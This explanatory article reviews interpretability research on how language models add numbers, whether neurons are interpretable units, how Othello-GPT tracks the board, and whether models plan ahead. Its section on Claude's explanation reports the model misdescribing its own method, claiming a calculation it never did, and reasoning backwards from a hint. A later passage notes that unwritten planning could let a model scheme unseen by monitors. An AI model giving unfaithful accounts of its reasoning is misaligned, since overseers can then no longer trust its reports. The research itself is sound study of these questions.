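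Several of Haiku's features closely resemble the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B. "The sum is near 92" is a range heuristic, and "the sum ends in 5" is a digit pattern. Lindsey and colleagues describe the pathways as heuristics that the model recombines. But the features work in order, from the separate numbers to the pair and then to the sum, and each stage uses the previous stage's output. The indirect heuristics in Llama3-8B were only weak evidence of such an order.

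Llama3-8B might contain lookup-table neurons that the labelling method missed. Nikankin and colleagues' five types include no rule for two numbers that end in a particular pair of different digits. A neuron that fires only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 would fire on about 2% of additions, while the rule "the result ends in 5" covers 10%. The neuron would score about 0.27 for that rule, below the threshold of 0.6, so it could be among the 9% of important neurons that got no label.

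### One feature in many kinds of text

The feature for 6 + 9 also fires in text with no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found this by looking through the passages that activate the feature most and working out why the next number might end in 5.

One passage is a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurement periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicts it will end at minute 45. Another is a business table in which costs rise from $26,880 to $35,820, an increase of about $9,000. The feature probably contributes to the "35", since 26 + 9 = 35.

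Academic citations are a more common case. One passage cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. The attribution graph for this prediction shares five features with the graphs for plain sums. These features combine with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year ending in 0. The model seems to split even the founding year into an approximate size and an exact last digit.

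Lindsey and colleagues then changed the model's activity to test whether the lookup-table feature affects the year. Suppressing it had little direct effect on the output, but weakened the features for the sum enough to change the prediction. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The researchers could predict which wrong answer the model would give, which is good evidence that the feature does what its label describes and doesn't merely accompany numbers ending in 5.

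The model also uses such features for intermediate results. Haiku correctly completes the code "assert (4 + 5) \* 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards 9, but together with features that indicate a further multiplication, they also activate features that lead to 27. Nobody has worked out how Haiku detects that a passage requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

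### Claude's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the conversation in which Claude described using the school method for 36 + 59. They found the same input, lookup-table and sum features behind its answer, 95, as in the shorter prompt.

Claude's explanation is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9. But the explanation describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens separately, while the graph shows an estimate of the whole sum instead. Attribution graphs capture only part of the computation, so this one can't rule out carrying, but it does show that the explanation omits a pathway that helps produce the answer.

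Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition from explanations people have written, most of which describe the school method, but learns to add through changes to its weights that make correct answers more likely. Nothing in that second process requires its method to match its explanation.

Claude gave the mismatched explanation after answering in one word. When a model writes out its working first, the written steps can be part of how it reaches the answer. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that matched its written reasoning. When it needed the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the suggested result.

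### How reliable are the graphs?

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including addition and planning in rhyming verse, come from that quarter. They describe these cases as examples of what the model can do and as a biased sample of its mechanisms. We therefore can't infer from the graph for 36 + 59 how often Haiku adds this way.

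The replacement model is also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues ran it without error corrections and measured how often it picked the same next token as the original model. For a small 18-layer model, their largest transcoder matched on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text. On individual prompts, the corrections make the replacement's output match the original's, but nobody can interpret the error nodes that supply them.

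The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows which information moved from 36 and 59 to the equals sign, but not why the attention heads moved it. This gap matters little for a simple sum, but more for the journal citation, where the model has to find the volume number among page numbers and initials.

The penalty on active features could also make the mechanism look more like a table than it is. Suppose Haiku represents last digits as positions on a circle. The waves that make up the circle would be active on almost every prompt, so the transcoder would be penalised for using them. It would incur a smaller penalty by learning ten features that each respond to a single digit, because only one would be active at a time. The resulting graph would show table entries even though the model represents digits as angles. The change from 1995 to 1998 doesn't rule this out,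 since moving the result to the right place on a circle would have the same effect.

### Separate digits in Llama

The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama3-8B suggest that the model divides up arithmetic differently from what Haiku's graph shows. Their test with carries is evidence that Llama3-8B doesn't use Haiku's method.

We can't tell from the published experiments on Haiku whether it differs from Llama in this respect. When the last digit of 1995 changes to 8, a model with separate digits should output 1998, because the tens digit stays the same. A model that combines rough size with the last digit should also output 1998, because that is the closest number to 1995 that ends in 8. Any answer ending in 5 has this problem, since it lies in the middle of its block of ten.

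A sum such as 39 + 59 = 98 would make a better test. If researchers replaced the feature for 9 + 9 with the one for 6 + 6, the last digit should become 2. A model that computes each digit separately would then answer 92, while a model that combines the sum's rough size with its last digit would answer 102, the number ending in 2 that is closest to 98.

The models also differ in what they have to do before they can add. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama3-8B can answer most plain sums if the last token collects the numbers in just two layers. Naganna and colleagues found that the same restricted route failed on word problems and code, but that these formats share many of the late neurons that produce the answer. Both results make sense if the formats need different preparation but the same calculation. In a word problem, the model must first work out which numbers matter and whether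 to add or subtract them, and the restriction removes most of the processing that does this.

Naganna and colleagues' probing results fit this explanation. They trained separate probes to read the answer in plain sums, code and word problems, and looked for the first layer where accuracy exceeded 50%. In each model, that layer was the same for all three formats, even though word problems are longer and need more interpretation. It was layer 19 in Llama3-8B, layer 18 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 14 in Llama-3.2-1B.

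The format can still matter a lot. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of these models, solved 73% of multiplications written as code, 48% of those in word problems and only 21% of plain ones. Simpler-looking prompts are evidently not always easier for a model, perhaps because code makes the operation clearer.

Naganna and colleagues also cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2025) that models first form an abstract representation of the operation in a word problem and then carry it out. A similar step is still an open question in Haiku, which must recognise that a citation calls for addition before its lookup-table features are useful. The older proposals that Naganna and colleagues list include *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, in which Deng and colleagues (2024) attributed arithmetic to matching patterns of symbols. A lookup table for last digits is arguably a form of pattern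 matching, but an estimate of the sum's size depends on what the numbers stand for.

### Are single neurons the right unit?

Anthropic chose features over neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a long-standing problem called polysemanticity. Its 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, which should arise when a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them.

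If that is generally true, labels such as "results from 150 to 180" could be convenient descriptions of fragments. The case for neurons has since become stronger, because Arora and colleagues used their finding about sparsity to build a complete method for tracing circuits through neurons without training a replacement.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparently unrelated jobs were extensions of one original job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

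Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes. The figure is also a poor measure of progress. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL. Both the tools and the standard had still changed between the two GPT-2 XL studies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), also warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

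According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. Both worries also apply to the broader arithmetic labels.

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more quantitatively in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations on every forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the rest.

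Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. Using the descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting the activation at each token is harder. When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after removing the neuron. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

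Their finding that strong activations matter most may not carry over to arithmetic, where a bag of heuristics relies on many small contributions. An analysis that keeps only strong activations might miss some of these, but not necessarily, because a neuron can fire strongly and still have little effect on the answer. For example, a neuron can fire strongly on every sum from 150 to 180 and add only a little to the logit of 158.

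Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, also returned to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John", a word that an automated description of its inputs doesn't mention.

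Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Both results support Nikankin and colleagues' method of labelling direct heuristics, which takes a neuron's output into account. They give less support to the labelling of indirect heuristics, whose outputs are harder to interpret.

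Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Similarly, in arithmetic, Llama3-8B still solved most of the problems relevant to a heuristic without that heuristic's neurons. Information can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable in each one.

The choice between neurons and features matters most for the lookup table, which researchers have seen clearly only in features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an attribution graph can use plain neurons instead of the transcoder's features. Building two graphs of 36 + 59 for the same Llama model, one from neurons and one from features, would help show whether the table is in the model itself or results from training the transcoder.

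## When does a collection of rules amount to an algorithm?

Researchers on both sides accept most of the neuron data but disagree about whether the rules form a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues describe the rules as independent and unrelated. On the Clock account, the model adds angles on circles, and each neuron is one part of that calculation.

### Why correct answers can't settle it

Rules like the three that picked out 158 earlier (from 150 to 180, ends in 8, remainder 2 after division by 3) can identify every number in that range except 150 and 180, which tie because both end in 0 and are divisible by 3. If the range stops at 179, there are no ties.

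If two different numbers leave the same remainders after division by several divisors, their difference is a multiple of every divisor, so it is at least the divisors' least common multiple, *L*. A range of *L* consecutive numbers therefore contains at most one number with any given set of remainders. When the divisors are 10, which gives the last digit, and 3, *L* is 30.

With larger divisors, the range becomes unnecessary. The divisors 7, 11 and 13 all appear among Nikankin and colleagues' modulo heuristics, and their least common multiple is 1,001, so the three remainders together identify any whole number from 0 to 999. For example, 158 is the only number in that range that leaves remainders of 4, 4 and 2. So 31 exact rules (7 + 11 + 13), one for each possible remainder, could pick out the answer to any problem whose result is a whole number below 1,000. Engineers have built computer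 hardware that calculates with remainders in this way, and they would call the method an algorithm.

A complete enough bag of exact rules is thus correct on every input it covers. Wrong answers are also inconclusive, because a model can carry out an algorithm imprecisely. We need tests that look at how the rules work together:

| Test | What one algorithm predicts | What unrelated rules predict |
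|---|---|---|
| Shared intermediate value | Later steps read a value that earlier steps computed | Each rule works separately from the numbers in the prompt |
| Order | Later steps fail if earlier ones have not run | The rules can apply in any order |
| New range | The method works on larger numbers than those in training | The method fails where the model has learned no rules |
| Short description | A brief description predicts what all the neurons do | Only the full list of rules does |

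### Shared values in arithmetic

Researchers have the most evidence on the first test. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the sum on circles, and this sum is a shared value because changing it changes the answer. The helix for *a* + *b* in GPT-J is also a shared value, although the evidence that later layers use it is less direct.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found another example in Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave the model additions and subtractions with results below 100, as text or as images, and recorded its activity just before it began to answer. In layer 43 of 48, they looked for a small set of directions that carry the result. Swapping two problems' activity along 22 directions made the model write the other problem's full answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the problem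 type.

Nine of these directions determine the next digit, while the other 13 have almost no effect on it. To find out what the 13 do, Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only the activity in those directions. The model still wrote the 5, but its second digit matched the other answer's in 77.6% of cases. It had evidently computed the whole number in advance and reused it for the second digit. Ministral-3-14B behaved the same way.

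This is good evidence of a shared value, but that value is the finished answer, close to the end of the network, and a bag of heuristics could have produced it. The experiment also suggests that circles matter less in some models than in others. The 11 directions that best fit periodic waves recovered 84% of the swap's effect in Llama3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

### Does the order matter?

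Contributions to the final logits can be added in any order, but the indirect heuristics and the staged features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that some earlier steps must happen in sequence. Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that the late neurons use number patterns from the first MLP layer. The school method requires much more order than this.

Long additions are a stricter test because of carrying. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three 10-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for carries from columns it has not yet written.

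They propose that it estimates the carry from all the columns to the right at once. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds column, the estimate is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the model should write 6, which is correct, since the sum is 651. This method has only two ordered steps, a weighted sum and then rounding, and it doesn't need to finish the units before starting on the tens.

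If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors should be common when it is close to a whole number. A true value of 0.98 means no carry, but a small error could push the estimate above 1 and make the digit one too high. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the model's mistakes. They also found that its final-layer activity changed smoothly with the estimate, and they used their account to detect and correct some errors.

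The proposal is partly an inference, since it rests on the assumption that the model adds each column correctly and that mistakes come from the carry. If it is right, Qwen3-4B follows a compact procedure that still gets some sums wrong. This would weaken one of Nikankin and colleagues' arguments, which contrasts Llama3-8B's imperfect accuracy with the robustness of a genuine algorithm.

### Numbers outside the training range

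There is very little evidence on the third test. Nobody has shown which of the sums with operands from 0 to 300 the models had seen in training. Even new pairs within a familiar range can't distinguish the two accounts, because a bag of rules can handle those too.

Tests on numbers beyond that range would be more informative. For instance, the 31 remainder rules can't distinguish 158 from 1,159, which is 1,001 larger. But Llama3-8B has no single token for 1,159, so it couldn't give that answer in one forward pass, whatever method it used to add. The small networks that learned the Clock algorithm can't be tested on larger numbers either, because addition modulo 113 has no numbers beyond 112.

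Models that write one digit at a time are better suited to this test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorts additions by their carries, including sums with no carry, one isolated carry, or a carry that runs through every digit. A model with only local rules should do much worse on long carry chains, especially when they are longer than any in its training data. Failure on these sums would not prove that the model lacks an algorithm, because a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass.

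### Is there a shorter description than the list?

One sentence describes all 31 remainder rules: for each of the divisors 7, 11 and 13, favour the numbers with the same remainder as the result. Unrelated rules would have no such summary. But the description has to predict what the neurons do as well as the answers. "Add the two numbers" describes the correct answers of every method, so we can't use it to identify the method a model uses.

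The small network trained on addition modulo 113 meets this standard because of its five-frequency formula. The 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B come fairly close, because a period and a direction describe much of what each one does. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted simple formulas to thousands of neurons, but each neuron has its own formula, so together they are still a long list.

Whether the heuristics in Llama3-8B amount to an algorithm depends on whether they form complete sets. Nikankin and colleagues allowed for 11 divisors, which gives 83 possible combinations of divisor and remainder. If the model has reliable neurons for every remainder of a divisor, one sentence can replace all the rules for that divisor. If it has neurons for remainders 1 and 4 after division by 7 but not for the others, the rules have to be listed individually. Counting which remainders and ranges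 the neurons cover would be a simple way to check whether the sets are complete. The rules' low recall suggests that the sets have gaps.

### Othello-GPT and its local rules

The same dispute has arisen over a model of Othello, a board game whose rules are short and fully known. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

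Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its only input is the sequence of squares played (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, *From States to Dynamics*, 2026). Nobody gave it the rules, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the move it ranked highest was legal in 99.94% of 58,992 positions.

OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board is a clear example of a shared intermediate value. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which linear probes read whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours" with more than 99% accuracy. Changing the activity along the probes' directions changed the model's moves to fit the altered board. Singh and colleagues also erased those directions after layer 5 and trained new probes, which did no better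 than guessing, so the model seems to have no second copy of the board.

Lin and colleagues, whose 2024 project Singh and colleagues extended, traced one rule the model uses to work out the board. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron 421 in layer 1 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses it if B4 is empty. The rule does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It can also be wrong, because it doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4. Later layers correct these mistakes.

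*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the note on this example, hypothesizes that many similar rules together compute the state of the whole board, but leaves testing this for later. The hypothesis fits another of the researchers' observations, that the model's estimate for a square often swings back and forth during the first five layers.

Their evidence about legal moves is broader. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found 610 neurons that each detect a group of such patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that are each specific to a single move covered 75% of the patterns equally well. Ablating the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, but hardly affected other moves. Ablating such neurons in the last layer instead raised the move's probability by 15%. Lin and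 colleagues could not rule out that the model had also learned a succinct algorithm, but their best guess was that it uses only a bag of independent heuristics.

Singh and colleagues, including two members of the earlier team, tested the idea more systematically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation using at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, or 45%. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, the model still mostly chose legal moves, whereas removing the neurons seriously damaged its performance.

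Singh and colleagues also removed only the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. The model's probability for that square fell by 5.7 percentage points when the pattern was present, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern made the same square legal. The probability rarely fell close to zero, so the model must have other ways of recognising the move. They conclude that the model combines rules with more distributed computation.

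### Could the network do better?

Readers who commented on Lin and colleagues' findings argued that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture allows. A person would follow the game by updating the board after every move. That takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers.

Attention can't simply copy the previous board either. Suppose the model finishes computing each board in layer 5. At move 20, it can read the finished board from move 19 only from layer 6 on, but by then it should already have finished the board for move 20. It therefore has to build each board from earlier ones that are only partly computed, and rules that are usually right are a reasonable way to do this.

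To find legal moves, an ordinary program could use a loop to run one check on every square, but a forward pass has no loops, so the network needs separate neurons for separate places. One commenter compared the network to a compiled program, which a processor runs as a long series of small checks. If the processor ran them all in parallel, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. The commenter suggested that such rules still amount to an algorithm if a short description can generate them.

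This suggestion applies differently to two parts of Othello-GPT. The 1,036 patterns all follow from one rule about trapping a line of discs, so the neurons that detect them could be a parallel version of one procedure, although we would also need to explain how the network groups the patterns. Neuron 421's rule is a better example of a heuristic because it is sometimes wrong, applies to one place, and does not follow from the rules of the game.

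In a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found evidence against the idea that single neurons handle disc flips. Maar defined rules such as "one disc will change colour on the diagonal that ends at C2" and looked for neurons that matched each rule. On each move, Maar left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged and set the others to their average activity. In most layers, this reproduced the model's flips no better than setting every neuron to its average. It did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched that much of the layer was left unchanged.

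Maar calls this mild evidence against the bag of heuristics. The experiment covered one family of rules and used a loose standard for matching. Maar also checked only one example thoroughly and doesn't rule out a bug in the code.

Another of Maar's findings, which may matter more, is that many attention heads seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that changed the disc's colour. A simplified version of this process agreed with the real attention layers on 82% of occupied squares. The process uses the partly finished boards that the commenters described. Different heads handle different regions, but one short description covers every square. This part of the model looks more like a general procedure than a list of local rules.

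How well the model handles unfamiliar games seems to depend on its training. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two sequences of moves led to the same board, that version could treat the same next move as legal after one sequence and illegal after the other. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem, but even that version becomes less reliable late in the game, giving illegal moves a combined probability of 7.1% by move 58.

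Nikankin and colleagues argue that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves in Othello, but that no heuristic is likely to generalise to all possible results in arithmetic. This is true of arithmetic in general, since numbers have no upper limit. But the range they tested is finite, as Othello is, so a complete list of rules would be enough for both.

### Are heuristics all there is?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data, and whose output later layers can use. It proposes heuristics, rather than features, as the basic unit of interpretability research, because a heuristic describes what a component does. On this view, networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.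 The post suggests more tentatively that more heuristics and better combinations could be enough for human-level AI and beyond.

In a later edit, the post's author calls the Llama3-8B result surprising support, since arithmetic is about as algorithmic as a task can be. The author accepts that a model might learn a general algorithm if trained long enough, but expects heuristic-based systems to become very powerful before then.

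The main weakness, which the author acknowledges, is that anything can count as a bag of heuristics if the bag is large enough. For example, the school method of column subtraction qualifies under the post's definition, because "if the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, borrow" is a simple, local rule whose output the next step uses. No finding about how models subtract could therefore contradict the hypothesis. Nikankin and colleagues make the riskier claim that the rules are unordered and unrelated.

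The author replies that one part of the hypothesis could be proved wrong, namely that people should be able to understand the heuristics, of which there might be between a thousand and a million in a forward pass. So far, Nikankin and colleagues have labeled most of the important arithmetic neurons, while Singh and colleagues' trees described fewer than half of the neurons in one layer of a much smaller model. Both results may overstate how much of a network consists of simple rules because, as the author points out, simple rules are the easiest thing for researchers to find.

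## What would separate planning from heuristics that resemble it?

Subtraction has a short exact procedure, yet Llama3-8B seems to do it largely with piecemeal rules. Many other tasks, such as writing a story, have no such procedure. Language models might therefore produce text that looks planned by following many local rules, without representing where the text is going. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains that planning matters for safety because a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output.

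### Does the argument carry over from arithmetic?

The school method for arithmetic is short, always right and described in many textbooks. If training doesn't produce a general procedure even for arithmetic, we have less reason to expect one for deciding how a story should end.

Addition is unusually well suited to piecemeal rules. With operands from 0 to 300, there are only 601 possible sums, so each is the answer to about 150 problems on average. A rule such as "the result ends in 8" applies to thousands of problems. Text is far more varied. Even if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10 billion ways to write the next ten words, and almost none of them would appear in a model's training data.

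A sum also ends as soon as the model writes the answer, whereas a plan for a word due ten tokens later has to remain available over several forward passes and influence the words in between. A rule that only raises the logit of the final word can't do this. In a rhyming couplet, for instance, the earlier words in the line have to make sense with the rhyme at its end.

These differences make arithmetic weak evidence about whether models plan, but they don't show that models do. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) suggest an intermediate possibility, that language models plan in a simple, heuristic way. They point out that people also have limited planning abilities in general but still plan ahead when they speak.

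### Reading a future word is not enough

One way to look for a plan is to check whether a model's activity reveals what it will write later. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded the activity of eight models at the end of a prompt, before they had written anything. They trained small classifiers to predict six properties of the response:

- its length;
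- the number of reasoning steps;
- which animal would appear in a story;
- which multiple-choice answer the model would pick after explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts.

The classifiers did better than chance on all six, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan part of their responses in advance. The classifiers also predicted a response's length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

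However, a classifier can predict a response from the prompt without finding a plan. For example, a difficult medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer, so activity that reflects the difficulty will help predict the error even if the model did not plan it.

Hanna and Ameisen give a simpler example, a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The model only has to add 2 each time, but a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers because the current one determines them. The probe can learn that 6 will lead to 12 even if nothing in the model represents 12 yet.

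Other researchers who equate planning with readable information face the same problem. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) use this as their working definition and acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that aren't there. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that future tokens become more predictable from two models' activity as context accumulates, and interprets this as stronger planning. But the output might just be settling into a pattern, as in the example of even numbers. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that information about a coming rhyme can be readable at a position where changing that information has almost no effect on the rhyme.

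Hanna and Ameisen tested Dong and colleagues' interpretation by repeating the animal experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the prompt's last token could often predict which of four common animals would appear. In Llama-3-8B, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first.

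The researchers then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan there, the model should have switched to the second animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The words before the animal also showed no clear sign of preparation. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

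The experiment doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, because the model could still read the rest of the prompt. The swap also worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen-3 models, and Llama-3-8B is the only model in this test that Dong and colleagues also studied. Dong and colleagues acknowledge they haven't established whether the information they found influences the response.

### Forward and backward planning

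Hanna and Ameisen say that a model is planning only if it represents a future word or concept in a way that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later, beyond the next token.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why they require both conditions. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would meet the first condition. But the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation of "Austin" probably doesn't influence that word.

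Maar and colleagues divide planning in the same way. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use a somewhat different test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They look for a feature that promotes a future token, then suppress that feature early. If the model is planning, the next token and at least one later token should change, and the future token should disappear. If the feature affects the output only just before the future token is due, they call the behaviour improvisation.

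In one example, Gemma-2-2B had to write code that sorts pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared. In other programming tasks, the same model improvised rather than planning ahead.

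This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, because the words that change don't have to lead up to the future token. Suppressing a feature might just disrupt the text. Nainani and colleagues allow for this with a "can't say" category, which covers cases where the output becomes nonsense or the future token already appears in the prompt.

### Computing ahead and leaving breadcrumbs

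A model can also prepare for later tokens without representing a goal. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which earlier computation can help with later predictions. In pre-caching, the model computes something useful for later tokens, even if it's useless for the next token. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes for the next token also happens to help later.

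To separate planning from heuristics that resemble it, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. Normally, an error in predicting one token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens, which can teach the model to prepare for later tokens. Their method, myopic training, blocks this influence. A myopic model can still use the results of earlier computations, but its training doesn't reward it for preparing.

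They first built a task in which preparation should help. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 – zₙ) × xₙ

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but it may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A model can compute one sine at each position and save it, or compute all ten when an answer requires them. When the switch was on 30% of the time, a small transformer with normal training had an error of 0.003, while the myopic version had an error of 1.03. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1.26. Probes also detected the sine of the current number after the normally trained model's first layer, before any answer required it.

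In ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training generally grew with size.

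Wu and colleagues' experiments measure how much models prepare for later computation, which is a different question from whether they work towards a chosen word. A saved sine, for example, is pre-caching but not a plan to output anything in particular. A planned word that shapes the words before it is useful immediately, so even a myopic model could learn to represent it. The small gap in GPT-2 is therefore not evidence against backward planning.

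### Three ways to arrive at "an"

English articles provide a small test of backward planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". It has to write "an" first, but the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. There are at least three ways to get it right:

- **A plan:** the model represents "accountant" in advance and uses it to choose "an".
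- **A direct link:** the model has learned that descriptions of financial work tend to precede "an", without representing the noun.
- **A single unit:** the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and simply starts writing it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this with 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". Always writing "a" would be correct 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. They traced the computation in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoder features similar to those in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. For each prompt, they looked for features active at "is" that promoted the expected noun or were active mostly on text containing it.

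Removing the "accountant" features should make "an" less likely if they help choose the article, but should change nothing if the model relies on a direct link from the description to the article. When the researchers set these features to zero on prompts the models had answered correctly, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features' activity by five on prompts the models had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, but boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

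Neither change had much effect on prompts that called for "a". This suggests that "a" is the default and that the models need the noun mainly to override it. A model can therefore write "a doctor" correctly without planning, so only prompts that call for "an" provide good evidence of planning.

The "accountant" features could still just happen to raise the logit of "an" directly, while some other mechanism detects that an article is due. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted or removed the noun features while freezing all the others, so that the change could not pass through later features. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. Much of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

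These results are good evidence against a direct link, but they don't rule one out. A feature could be selected if "accountant" appeared in five of the ten passages that activated it most, so some of the selected features might represent the topic of accounting instead of the word.

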